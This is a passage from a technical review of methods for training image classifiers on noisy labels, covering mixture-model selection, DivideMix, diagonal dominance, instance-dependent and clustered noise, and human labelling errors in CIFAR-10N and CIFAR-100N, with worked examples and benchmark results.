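| 0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 84.8% | 55.9% |
| 80% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

In the last two rows, about 45% and 72% of the labels are actually wrong. Stopping at the best epoch would avoid most of the damage, but finding that epoch requires correctly labelled images, which people with noisy data often lack.

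Arazo and colleagues assume that the losses come from two overlapping distributions, one for clean examples and one for mislabelled ones. They use beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and can be lopsided. Clean losses pile up close to zero, and a symmetric bell curve fits that badly. The density of Beta(α, β) at a loss ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(α−1) · (1 − ℓ)^(β−1). After an initial period of training on all the data, they fit the mixture after every epoch:

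1. Compute the cross-entropy loss of every training example and divide it by the largest one, so that all the losses lie between 0 and 1.
2. For each example, use the current estimates to compute the probability that its loss came from each distribution.
3. For each distribution, compute the mean m and variance s² of all the losses, weighted by those probabilities. The new parameters are α = m · (m(1 − m)/s² − 1) and β = α(1 − m)/m. The distribution's new weight is the average of its probabilities.
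4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times.

In step 3, for example, a mean of 0.667 and a variance of 0.0317 give α = 4 and β = 2.

Suppose that the fit gives the clean distribution, Beta(1, 6), a weight of 0.6 and the mislabelled one, Beta(4, 2), a weight of 0.4. The network gives the label of some photograph a probability of 0.05, so its loss is 3.0. If the largest loss in the data set is 10, the normalised loss is 0.3. The clean density there is 6 × 0.7⁵ = 1.008, and the mislabelled density is 20 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.378. The posterior, meaning the probability that the photograph is mislabelled given its loss, is

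0.4 × 0.378 / (0.4 × 0.378 + 0.6 × 1.008) = 0.151 / 0.756 = 20%.

The same calculation gives 95% for a normalised loss of 0.6, and the posterior passes 50% at a loss of about 0.39. The method doesn't need a noise rate as input, because the fit estimates it as the weight of the higher-loss distribution, here 40%.

Arazo and colleagues keep suspicious examples but train on a blend of the recorded label and the network's own prediction, weighted by the posterior probability that the label is wrong. If the photograph above has the label "dog" and the network predicts "cat", its new target is 80% "dog" and 20% "cat". With a posterior of 95%, the target would be almost entirely "cat", and training would barely push the network to memorise "dog".

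Arazo and colleagues used the mixture's posterior to weight each label against the network's prediction. With 80% of the labels randomised, this raised last-epoch accuracy from 25.3% to 64.2%. Adding mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels, gave the best results. In a longer run of 300 epochs, the combination ended at 86.6%, compared with 46.7% for mixup alone. Replacing the posterior with a fixed 80–20 split between label and prediction lowered accuracy to 74.6%, so the mixture accounts for about 12 points of the result.

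The fitted posterior also separated clean from mislabelled examples with an AUC above 0.98 at 20%, 50% and 80% noise. The training discouraged memorisation, so this result does not show that losses from plain training separate the groups equally well.

With 90% of the labels randomised, the combination with mixup fell to 9.9% accuracy, no better than guessing. With no label noise, it ended at 93.4%, below the 95.2% for mixup alone, because the method sometimes replaced correct labels with wrong predictions.

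Arazo and colleagues found that a pretrained network easily fit the wrong labels in Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs, within one epoch of fine-tuning. This left little difference in loss for their mixture model to use. Their method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with 69% for the ordinary loss. Freezing the pretrained weights does not solve this problem. Li and Wang trained only a small classifier on top of the frozen network and found that the loss distributions of clean and mislabelled skin images still overlapped by 53% to 61%. At 20% symmetric noise, the average loss was 1.36 for clean images and 2.23 for mislabelled ones, with standard deviations of 0.66 and 0.88.

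### DivideMix

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, combined Co-teaching's two networks with a mixture model. They also found a use for the rejected examples, since an image can still be informative when its label is wrong. Their method is semi-supervised, meaning that it learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together:

1. Train both networks on all the data with the ordinary loss for a warm-up period, which is 10 epochs on CIFAR-10.
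2. At the start of each later epoch, fit a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves) to each network's normalised losses. An example's clean probability w is the posterior of the Gaussian with the lower mean.
3. Keep the labels of examples with w of at least 0.5 and delete the other labels. Each network trains on the division that the other network's losses produced.
4. Replace each remaining label with w × label + (1 − w) × prediction. For each example without a label, use the average prediction of both networks over several randomly altered copies of the image.
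5. Sharpen these targets, so that the likeliest class gains probability, then blend pairs of examples as in mixup and train on the result.

Suppose a photograph labelled "cat" has w = 0.8 and the network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each. The photograph's target becomes 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". Sharpening squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.988 and 0.012.

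Li and colleagues report that DivideMix finished training with test accuracies of 94.4% and 92.9% on CIFAR-10 with 50% and 80% of the labels randomised. They list 91.9% and 86.6% for Arazo and colleagues' method, and 57.9% and 26.1% for training with the ordinary loss, all with the same architecture. DivideMix had some advantage because Li and colleagues chose the weight of its unlabelled examples for each noise level on a small validation set.

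The DivideMix experiments also measured how much the second network matters. When one network divided its own data, last-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.2 to 1.0 points lower than that of a single network from the normal pair. On CIFAR-100 with 90% of the labels randomised, it was 2 points lower. In Han and colleagues' experiment with pair noise, the second network raised accuracy by more than 14 points. The second network may matter less in DivideMix because of the semi-supervised steps. An example that DivideMix wrongly rejects still takes part in training with a guessed label, and one that it wrongly accepts gets a partly corrected label, so an early mistake does less harm.

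The first version of the method failed under asymmetric noise. When 40% of the labels in some classes were switched to a similar class, the network fitted the wrong labels within the ten warm-up epochs. Its predictions became so confident that most normalised losses were close to zero, and the mixture model could no longer separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues therefore penalised confident predictions during warm-up by subtracting the prediction's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, from the loss.

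In a two-class example, if the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the entropy 0.06, so the loss minus the entropy is −0.05. At a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 and the entropy 0.67, which gives −0.16. The less confident prediction has the lower total, so the network stops well short of certainty and the losses stay spread out. With the penalty, DivideMix ended at 92.1% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for training with the ordinary loss.

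The two papers reach different conclusions about which mixture to use. Arazo and colleagues found the beta mixture better than the Gaussian. At 80% noise, its AUC was 0.98 against 0.94, and final accuracy was 86.6% against 83.5%. Li and colleagues report that the beta mixture tends to produce flat distributions and fails on asymmetric noise. Both could be right, since Arazo and colleagues compared the mixtures on symmetric noise. But Li and colleagues give no matching figures, so their claim is harder to judge.

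The methods perform more similarly on real label errors. DivideMix reached 74.8% accuracy on Clothing1M, less than four points above Arazo and colleagues' method. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reached 74.9% with a much simpler method. It trains two networks separately until they converge, using a variant of dropout that randomly cuts off all but the first few channels of a layer, then fine-tunes the pair with Co-teaching, dropping a fixed 30% of examples. The dropout variant alone gave 73.1%, and part of the remaining gain may come from averaging two networks. The result suggests that selection can start late if regularisation has kept the network from memorising wrong labels until then.

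### Three groups instead of two

A two-component mixture has no separate component for examples that are hard but correctly labelled. Werner, Oexle and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*, use three components. Their task is to classify frames of the digestive tract, filmed by a swallowed camera, as normal or abnormal. They train a small network three times, average each frame's loss, and fit three Gaussians. The Gaussian with the lowest mean represents correctly labelled frames, the middle one represents frames that are difficult to learn, and the highest represents wrongly labelled frames. They treat only the probability of belonging to the highest group as evidence of a wrong label. They flip the labels that look most clearly wrong, train three more networks, and remove the frames that still look mislabelled.

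They tested this by flipping labels in a set of about 47,000 frames, mostly on frames that the networks found uncertain, which makes the test harder than random flipping:

| Labels flipped | Flipped labels corrected or removed | Correctly labelled frames removed |
|---|---|---|
| 471 (1%) | 456 | 916 |
| 2,360 (5%) | 2,262 | 975 |
| 4,722 (10%) | 4,355 | 991 |

The method found 92% to 97% of the errors. But at 1% noise it removed twice as many good frames as errors, so the number of good frames lost for each error caught depends heavily on the noise rate.

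Werner and colleagues then applied the method to 3.5 million frames with their original labels. It changed 31,650 labels and removed 167,709 frames. Three gastroenterologists, two of whom had helped create the data set, reviewed 100 frames drawn from the 500 most suspicious. At least two of the three judged 78 of the labels wrong (29 of the 30 abnormal labels and 49 of the 70 normal ones). The share of wrong labels is probably lower among the other 199,000 or so flagged frames. Cleaning the training data still raised the F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct, from 53.7% to 71.6% on an unchanged test set.

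*LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) also fits three Gaussians, but to a trust value α that the network learns for each example alongside its weights. Trust starts at 1, and the training target is α × label + (1 − α) × prediction. The gradient for α equals the example's loss minus the entropy of the prediction, so trust falls only when the loss exceeds this entropy, which measures the network's uncertainty.

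If the network is evenly split between "cat" and "dog", the loss and the entropy are both 0.69, so trust does not change. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "dog", the loss is 2.30 and the entropy is 0.33, so trust drops. An ambiguous image is therefore not treated as mislabelled just because its loss is fairly high.

Only the lowest-trust group gets new labels. In early trials with two groups, Moturu and colleagues found that the method changed many correct labels in borderline cases. On one set of medical images with 20% symmetric noise, trust separated wrong from clean labels with an AUC of 0.98. Across ten such sets at 50% noise, average last-epoch accuracy rose from 58.8% to 80.2%. However, a three-part mixture always returns three groups, even when the labels are all correct. On a set of pathology images with 10% noise, last-epoch accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.5%.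 *MANTRA* (2025), which drops noisy examples during fine-tuning, uses a statistical criterion that penalises extra components, which could help avoid splitting data that form a single group.

A single mixture for the whole data set is too coarse for some tasks. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained small models to find names in text, using labels produced by large language models. They fitted beta mixtures to the model's confidence on words where its prediction disagreed with the label, and left out the words that the mixture classed as mislabelled. On biomedical texts, where most of the label errors were missed names, a single mixture for all disagreements lowered the average F1 score from 69.6% to 64.4%. A mixture only for words that were labelled as ordinary text but that the model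 took for names raised the score from 69.6% to 70.7%. On one set of news texts, where the labelling models often gave a name the wrong type, a mixture for words labelled as names worked best, raising the score from 73.7% to 75.7%.

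## When the wrong labels follow a pattern

In the tests described so far, selection by loss worked well on symmetric noise and less well when examples of one class were mislabelled as a similar class. Gui and colleagues worked out the conditions the transition matrix must meet for wrong labels to have higher losses than right ones. Their result assumes that every image has one true class and that the chance of each label depends only on that class.

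### The loss at the optimum

Take an image whose true class is i. It carries label j with probability T(i, j), so its average cross-entropy loss over the possible labels is

−T(i, 1) log p₁ − T(i, 2) log p₂ − … − T(i, K) log p_K,

where p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one class to another cannot lower the total, so the slope −T(i, j)/p_j must be the same for every class. That makes p_j proportional to T(i, j), and since both sets of numbers add up to 1, p_j equals T(i, j).

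With unlimited noisy data, the best possible network therefore outputs row i of the transition matrix for an image of true class i, so the image has a loss of −log T(i, j) if its label is j. In the earlier matrix for cats, dogs and fish, a dog labelled "dog" has a loss of 0.36, a cat labelled "dog" has 1.27 and a fish labelled "dog" has 1.90.

Among images labelled j, the clean ones have lower loss when T(j, j) is larger than every other entry in its column. Gui and colleagues also require it to be the largest entry in its row, and call the two conditions together diagonal dominance. The row condition determines whether the network's most probable class is the true one, and doesn't affect the order of the losses within a label.

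A real network only approximates this optimum. Suppose each of its probabilities is within ε of the optimal value. A clean example then gets a probability of at least T(j, j) − ε and a mislabelled one gets at most T(i, j) + ε, so the clean example still has the lower loss if ε is less than half the difference between T(j, j) and T(i, j). With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, ε must be below (0.60 − 0.044)/2 = 0.28. With 40% pair noise, it must be below (0.60 − 0.40)/2 = 0.10, about a third as much error at the same noise rate.

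A network that has memorised a wrong label is far outside these limits. Under 40% pair noise, it gives the label a probability near 0.99, while the optimum is 0.40. The theorem therefore applies to a network that has learnt the shared patterns but has not yet memorised much. Gui and colleagues expect the condition to hold for only part of a real data set after the warm-up, which is enough to pick out a small clean subset.

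### Two examples where a low loss misleads

Suppose someone relabels 60% of each class as the next class, so that most cats are labelled "dog", most dogs "fish" and so on. The loss at the optimum is −log 0.4 = 0.92 for a correct label and −log 0.6 = 0.51 for a wrong one. Wrong labels now have the lower loss, so a method that keeps the 40% of images with the lowest losses keeps only mislabelled ones. Training longer or on more data would not help, because the network correctly predicts the most common label for each class.

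The next example satisfies diagonal dominance and still causes trouble. It has four classes, A to D, and the labels for C and D are all correct. Class A is labelled A 40% of the time, B 30% and D 30%. Class B is labelled B 55% of the time and C 45%.

| True class | Label | Share of the class | Loss at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 100% | 0 |
| D | D | 100% | 0 |
| B | B | 55% | 0.60 |
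| B | C | 45% | 0.80 |
| A | A | 40% | 0.92 |
| A | B | 30% | 1.20 |
| A | D | 30% | 1.20 |

An image of class B labelled "C" has a lower loss than a correctly labelled image of class A. Each class has 1,000 images, and 2,950 labels are correct overall. Selecting the 2,950 images with the lowest losses keeps 2,550 correctly labelled images of B, C and D, 400 of the B images labelled "C", and no images of A. Co-teaching lost three rare skin diagnoses in a similar way, although the rarity of those classes also played a part.

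Losses are comparable only between examples with the same label, and within each label they rank the images correctly. Every correct B has a lower loss than every A labelled "B", and every correct C has a lower loss than every B labelled "C". Ranking the images separately for each label therefore selects exactly the correctly labelled ones, provided the number to keep for each label is known.

### Mean loss, label by label

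Gui and colleagues use per-example loss to select training data. They train a network on all the noisy data and average each example's loss over the epochs, because the loss fluctuates a lot from one epoch to the next. They then rank the examples within each label by mean loss, keep the lowest ones and train a new network on them.

For a label with noise rate η, the method keeps a fraction of the examples equal to the larger of 1 − 1.2η and 0.8(1 − η), which is 52% at a noise rate of 40%. Keeping slightly less than the fraction that is correctly labelled loses some good data but avoids the examples that are hardest to judge. The method also limits how many examples the cleaner classes contribute, so that they don't crowd out the noisier ones in the second round of training.

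Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the theory with uniform noise, pair noise and structured noise, in which trucks become automobiles, birds become airplanes, deer become horses, and cats and dogs swap labels. With uniform noise, whose replacement labels can include the true one, the mean losses of clean and mislabelled images formed two clear peaks, even with 60% of the labels randomised. With pair noise, the peaks were already blurred at 30% and 40%. At 50% and 60%, where diagonal dominance fails, many mislabelled images had lower losses than clean ones.

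Structured noise at 50% and 60% also gave some mislabelled images lower losses than clean ones, though the column condition suggests that this affects only some classes. At 60%, most trucks are labelled "automobile", and a network at the optimum would classify them as automobiles. But among the images labelled "automobile", the real automobiles have a loss of 0 and the trucks have a loss of 0.51, so ranking by loss within that label still separates them. At the optimum, "cat" and "dog" are the only labels under which mislabelled images have lower losses than clean ones.

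They also measured how many of the selected images had correct labels when every method kept the same share of the data:

| Selection method | 50% uniform | 90% uniform | 40% pair | 40% structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 92.25% | 32.68% | 81.36% | 90.58% |
| Mean loss, all labels together | 94.59% | 46.72% | 84.60% | 91.98% |
| Mean loss, label by label | 94.65% | 46.91% | 84.68% | 94.96% |

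Averaging the loss over epochs accounts for nearly all of the gain on uniform and pair noise. Ranking examples separately within each label adds about three points on structured noise and almost nothing elsewhere, as expected, because uniform and pair noise treat every class alike. Under structured noise, five of the ten labels contain no errors, so ranking within those labels cannot select a mislabelled example. At 90% uniform noise, only 19% of examples are correctly labelled, and more than half of even the best selection is mislabelled.

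Cleaner selections led to better classifiers. With 40% structured noise, the new network reached 87.9% test accuracy, compared with 77.8% for Co-teaching and 75.8% for plain training. With 40% pair noise, the figures were 86.6%, 71.8% and 56.1%. These experiments used the true noise rates. On part of WebVision, a collection of web images with roughly 20% wrong labels, nobody knows the noise rate of each class, so Gui and colleagues kept 76% of the examples with each label. Their method beat Co-teaching there by only two points, 65.6% to 63.6%.

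They also varied the size of the training set. Networks trained on all the noisy data had a wider gap between the losses of clean and mislabelled examples than networks trained on a quarter, a half or three quarters of it, and the selected images were cleaner. This fits the tolerance result, because more data should bring a network closer to the optimum.

### Noise that depends on the image

With instance-dependent noise, each image has its own transition probabilities, which determine its loss at the optimum, −log T(i, j). A class-level matrix can then hide cases where wrong labels have lower loss than correct ones. Suppose annotators confuse cats with dogs in 60% of blurred photographs and 10% of sharp ones, and half of the photographs of each class are blurred. The average error rate is 35%, so the class-level matrix has 0.65 on the diagonal and satisfies diagonal dominance. Yet a blurred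 cat labelled "dog" has a loss of 0.51, lower than the 0.92 for a blurred dog labelled "dog".

*Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the true label is the most likely one for every image. Even then, a wrongly labelled image can have a lower loss than a correctly labelled one with the same label. Suppose a dog photograph gets the label "dog" with probability 0.40 and each of two other labels with probability 0.30, while a cat photograph gets the label "dog" with probability 0.45 but is still more likely to be labelled "cat". If a network predicts these probabilities, the cat labelled "dog" has a loss of 0.80 and the correctly labelled dog has a loss of 0.92.

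Selection also changes which images the network sees. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that small-loss selection drifts towards the clean regions of the data, such as high-quality pictures. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, add that selection can have this problem even when it removes exactly the wrong labels. If the errors depend only on the class, removing them discards a random part of each class. But if annotators mislabel every image near the boundary between cats and dogs, removing the errors leaves no images there for the network to learn the boundary from.

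They also tested whether the labelling errors in Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs, depend only on a photograph's true class. If they did, the best way to predict the noisy labels would be to name the most frequent noisy label for each true class. From a subset of 14,000 photographs with checked labels, they estimated that this method would be wrong 38.2% of the time. A network trained on half of the million photographs was wrong about the noisy labels of the other half only 16.1% of the time. The chance of such a result under class-dependent noise is below 10^−21,250. That figure treats the estimated label frequencies as exact, but an estimate from 14,000 photographs is unlikely to be off by 22 percentage points, the gap between the two error rates.

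The network had learnt errors that recur on similar photographs, and the out-of-sample loss misses such errors too.

To study such errors in a controlled setting, Chen and colleagues take the images that a trained network most easily confuses with another class and relabel them as that class. Networks fit this noise more easily than the same amount of symmetric noise. Their test accuracy still rises before it falls, but its peak is lower. On MNIST, it starts to fall very early in training, so a low loss indicates a correct label only briefly.

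They found that the probability the network gives an image's true class often rises and falls several times before the network memorises the wrong label. The timing varies widely between images, so no single stopping point suits all of them. They instead average the network's predictions for each image over all of training, then train again using the averages as labels. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, three rounds of this gave 83.0% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for Co-teaching and 75.7% for plain training.

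Co-teaching did worse than plain training in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which used a different recipe for instance-dependent noise and a different network. Their own method, CORES², appears in the last row of these CIFAR-10 results:

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.2% | 75.2% | 44.6% |
| Co-teaching | 88.7% | 69.5% | 34.6% |
| CORES² | 89.5% | 82.8% | 79.7% |

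Plain training reached 74.1% accuracy with 60% symmetric noise, 30 points more than with the same amount of instance-dependent noise. On CIFAR-100 with 60% instance-dependent noise, Co-teaching fell to 7.1%, against 25.3% for plain training. The two studies agree that Co-teaching helps slightly at 20% noise, so the recipe seems to matter mostly at high rates. Song and colleagues offer a reason for the mixed results: selection methods do not formally assume that errors depend only on the class, so they often still work when errors depend on more than that, but they separate right labels from wrong ones less well.

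Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, argue that the source of label errors matters as well as their rate. They damaged inputs, for example with blur, fog or missing values, and had a pool of classifiers label the damaged versions. Specks of noise can close the open top of a handwritten 4, so the classifiers label it a 9. They built 90 benchmarks this way from two image sets and a table of census-style records. Co-teaching and DivideMix failed on some of them in ways that did not appear at similar noise rates when the errors came from imperfect labellers. A 4 damaged in this way resembles real 9s, so a network that trains on the damaged image can fit the label "9" early, without memorising it.

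Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that without clean examples or strong assumptions, the worst-case error of any method, including those that use the loss, is at least a constant times the average noise rate. The blurred photographs show why. If 60% of the blurred animals of some kind are labelled "dog", they may be cats that annotators usually get wrong or dogs that annotators usually get right. The data and the losses are the same in both cases.

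### Comparing labels for one image

When losses are not comparable between images, one can instead compare a single image's losses under each possible label. CORES² gives each image its own threshold, the average of its losses under all K labels, and treats the recorded label as wrong if that label's loss is at or above the threshold.

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "fish" 0.1. The losses are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, and their average is 1.42. The label "dog" fails the test because its loss is above the average, and "cat" passes because its loss is below it. Cheng and colleagues prove that the test never rejects a correct label to which the network gives a probability above 1/K. This is because the average of the K losses is at least log K, and a label with a probability above 1/K has a loss below log K.

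The test can be too lenient when there are many classes. With ten classes and probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.37 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the others, the average loss is 3.84. The label "dog" has a loss of 0.99 and passes easily. CORES² therefore trains with an extra term that rewards confident predictions. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.991 and each other class 0.001, the average rises to 6.22 and the loss of "dog" to 6.91, so "dog" fails. Unlike Co-teaching, the method does not need the noise rate.

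A simpler test keeps an example only if its label is the network's most probable class. At the optimum, this test works whenever the row condition holds. In the example with classes A to D, it keeps exactly the clean images and doesn't require knowing how many there are. If 60% of each class is mislabelled as the next class, it keeps exactly the mislabelled images.

Li and Wang compared this agreement test with ranking by loss, using small classifiers on frozen image features. With 40% symmetric noise on their skin photographs, 95.2% of the images picked by loss had correct labels, against 82.2% of those picked by agreement. Both methods kept 39% of the images. With 40% asymmetric noise, the share with correct labels fell 13 points to 82.2% for loss and 3 points to 79.2% for agreement. When ranking by loss kept about 60% of the images under asymmetric noise, close to the share that was actually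 clean, only 68.4% of them had correct labels.

Under asymmetric noise, a chain of three classifiers, each trained only on the images whose labels the previous one agreed with, reached an average per-class accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 53.6% for plain training. The chain also beat the early-learning regulariser of Liu and colleagues under asymmetric noise, but under symmetric noise the regulariser reached 55.6% and the chain 51.9%. When the kind of noise is unknown, Li and Wang recommend the chain if some classes are much rarer than others, and the regulariser if the classes are balanced.

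### Clusters of wrong labels

The kinds of noise described so far mostly leave the right label in the majority among similar images. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studied noise in which the wrong labels are on images far from the boundaries between classes and form clusters. The overall noise rate may be 40%, but most of the similar images within a cluster share the same wrong label. A network therefore learns that label as a shared pattern, just as it would learn a correct one.

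On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise of this kind, networks fitted the wrong labels before the right ones. At epoch 5, the mislabelled images tended to have lower losses than the correctly labelled ones, and the two groups' losses then became almost indistinguishable. Selecting small-loss examples early in training would therefore pick a disproportionate share of mislabelled images, and selecting them later would be close to random.

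Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods for training on noisy labels. These are the average test accuracies over the last ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Their instance-dependent noise follows Chen and colleagues' recipe, and ELR is the early-learning regulariser:

| Method | 40% symmetric | 40% instance-dependent | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64.8% | 74.1% | 55.7% | 35.7% |
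| Co-teaching | 84.7% | 73.0% | 55.5% | 13.0% |
| T-Revision | 86.6% | 69.2% | 55.0% | 34.0% |
| RoG | 74.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 35.9% |
| DivideMix | 94.7% | 82.9% | 57.7% | 16.2% |
| AdaCorr | 86.8% | 79.1% | 54.9% | 34.7% |
| Peer Loss | 86.9% | 74.4% | 53.7% | 34.4% |
| ELR | 87.8% | 78.1% | 56.5% | 30.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 84.2% | 82.1% | 52.5% | 26.7% |
| PGDF | 96.0% | 84.3% | 56.3% | 30.1% |
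| ProMix | 96.9% | 91.0% | 44.1% | 21.3% |
| SOP | 95.5% | 82.9% | 61.9% | 36.5% |

Ten of the 11 methods lost between 29 and 53 points of accuracy when 40% BadLabel noise replaced 40% symmetric noise, and the other, RoG, lost 11 points. Six of the 11 did worse than plain training at 40% BadLabel noise, and nine did at 60%. At 60%, the methods that select examples by loss fell furthest below plain training, Co-teaching by 23 points and DivideMix by 19. Lower noise rates did less harm, and ProMix still reached 94.6% accuracy at 20%.

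RoG builds a new classifier on the network's hidden features, where the true classes can stay separate, rather than relying on the loss to find errors. On CIFAR-100 with 40% BadLabel noise it reached 58.6% accuracy, only two points lower than with symmetric noise.

BadLabel is a worst case, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such noise. Ordinary annotators are unlikely to mislabel whole clusters of typical images, but an automatic rule might. For example, a rule that labels each photograph by the section of the website where it appears would mislabel every jacket from a shop that files its jackets under "shirts".

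### Restoring the separation

Zhang and colleagues found that a small change to the labels restores the difference in loss. After a few epochs of training, they shifted each label in the direction that raised its loss most, then recomputed the loss. The mislabelled images went from having lower losses than the correctly labelled ones to having higher losses.

The arithmetic suggests why. A label is a list with a 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the entry for class k is −log p_k, so the shift adds −λ log p_k to each entry, where λ sets its strength. The entries for unlikely classes grow most. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the class with the largest entry becomes the new label:

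- A network gives the assigned label a probability of 0.95 and the least likely class 0.001. The entries become 1.01 and 1.38, so the least likely class becomes the label and the loss jumps from 0.05 to 6.9.
- A network gives the assigned label a probability of 0.5 and the least likely class 0.01. The entries become 1.14 and 0.92, so the label stays and the loss remains 0.69.

The shift penalises labels that the network already fits with confidence. Early in training on BadLabel data, these labels are mostly wrong, but with symmetric noise they would be mostly correct, and a strong shift would do harm. The strength λ therefore has to be tuned to the noise, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning needs to become more efficient.

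Their method, Robust DivideMix, uses the shift only once, to choose the first clean subset after the warm-up. In later epochs, it fits a mixture model to the ordinary losses, as DivideMix does, but accepts the new division only if the fit converges quickly. Slow convergence suggests that the losses do not form two groups.

On CIFAR-10 with BadLabel noise, Robust DivideMix ended with 86.0% accuracy at a noise rate of 40% and 73.3% at 60%, far above all 11 other methods. At 80% noise it reached only 25.2%. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, it reached 45.3%, a small gain over DivideMix's 40.9%, and RoG did better than either.

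The protection can also lower accuracy on other kinds of noise. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, Robust DivideMix ended at 84.0% and DivideMix at 93.5%. With 80% symmetric noise, the figures were 61.0% and 81.6%. On Clothing1M the two were nearly equal, at 74.1% and 74.8%.

Examples planted to tie a hidden trigger to a chosen label can also have unusually low losses. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) found that, in all nine attacks it tested, the average loss of these examples fell much faster in the first epochs than the loss of clean examples. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes this as the usual pattern but reports exceptions for one attack, BadNets, where the planted examples' loss fell more slowly.

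## Human labelling errors before and after the network has fitted them

Most of the wrong labels in the experiments so far came from a random number generator or another network. People make different mistakes, which are easy to study in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two sets of human labels for the CIFAR images, because the original labels show which human labels are wrong.

### How people mislabelled the CIFAR images

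For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, labelled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They earned three cents for every ten images, plus bonuses for doing more. Nobody checked their answers against the original labels, although workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern lost their access. The three labels per image give several versions of the data set:

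- The "aggregate" set takes the majority label, or a random one if all three differ. 9.0% of its labels are wrong.
- The "random-1" set takes the first worker's label, and 17.2% are wrong. The sets for the second and third workers have 18.1% and 17.6%.
- The "worst" set takes a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, and 40.2% are wrong.

The worst set contains real human mistakes, but its error rate is not what a project would get from hired annotators, because the set combines the mistakes of three people. All three workers chose the correct label for 59.8% of the images and the same label for 60.3%, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%, or 240 images. If the workers' mistakes had been independent, about 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that several people mislabelled some of the same images.

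In CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image by choosing one of 20 superclasses (broad groups) and then a class within it. 40.2% of the class labels are wrong, and 25.6% are in the wrong superclass. The errors are very uneven across classes. Each class has 500 images, but workers used "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one, so a network that learns these labels perfectly would still predict the wrong class. Some errors are debatable. Workers tended to label photographs of a man holding a flatfish "man", while the official label is usually "flatfish".

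The paper also tested whether the errors depend on the image as well as its class. It divided the images of each true class into five groups of similar images and compared how often each group received each wrong label. Errors that a computer drew from the same overall transition matrix occurred at nearly the same rates across the groups, but the human error rates varied much more. If the errors depended only on the class, the chance of a difference this large would be about 2 × 10^−36.

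Networks trained on human errors also usually had lower test accuracy than those trained on artificial ones. A 34-layer network trained on the worst set reached 77.7%, nine points less than with computer-generated errors from the same transition matrix. The gap was 4.4 points for the aggregate set and 1.2 points for CIFAR-100N. Methods designed for noisy labels had smaller gaps on the worst set. Co-teaching+, a later version of Co-teaching, did 2.6 points worse on human errors than on artificial ones, DivideMix did 0.3 points worse, and the early-learning regulariser did 1.6 points better.

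Networks became confident about wrong answers more readily when the errors were human. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* counts an image as memorised when the network gives some class a probability above 0.95. This measures confidence, not whether the network had to see the image to predict its label. The two can differ for human errors because people tend to mislabel misleading images. If a worker labelled a blurred truck as an automobile because it looks like one, a network can fit the wrong label with less need to memorise that particular image.

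### The loss after two epochs and after forty

Li and colleagues, who derived the factor 1 − p for networks with a softmax output, measured how well the loss itself separates wrong labels from right ones as training continues. They used two networks pretrained on ImageNet: ViT-S, a small transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. They fine-tuned each for 40 epochs with the ordinary loss, five times per setting, and kept copies along the way. They then scored 5,000 random training images with each copy. These are the separation AUCs of the loss for ViT-S:

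| Labels | After epoch 2 | After epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N aggregate | 0.990 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10N random-1 | 0.993 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10N worst | 0.980 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.999 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 0.992 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.932 | 0.799 |

ConvNeXt-T's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.741 on the worst set. By epoch 40 the networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in the human-labelled sets. An AUC of 0.757 means that the wrong label has the higher loss in about three of four pairs of one wrong and one right label, so the ranking keeps some information after the network has fitted the wrong labels. But all the losses are small by then, and they don't indicate a threshold for separating wrong labels from right ones.

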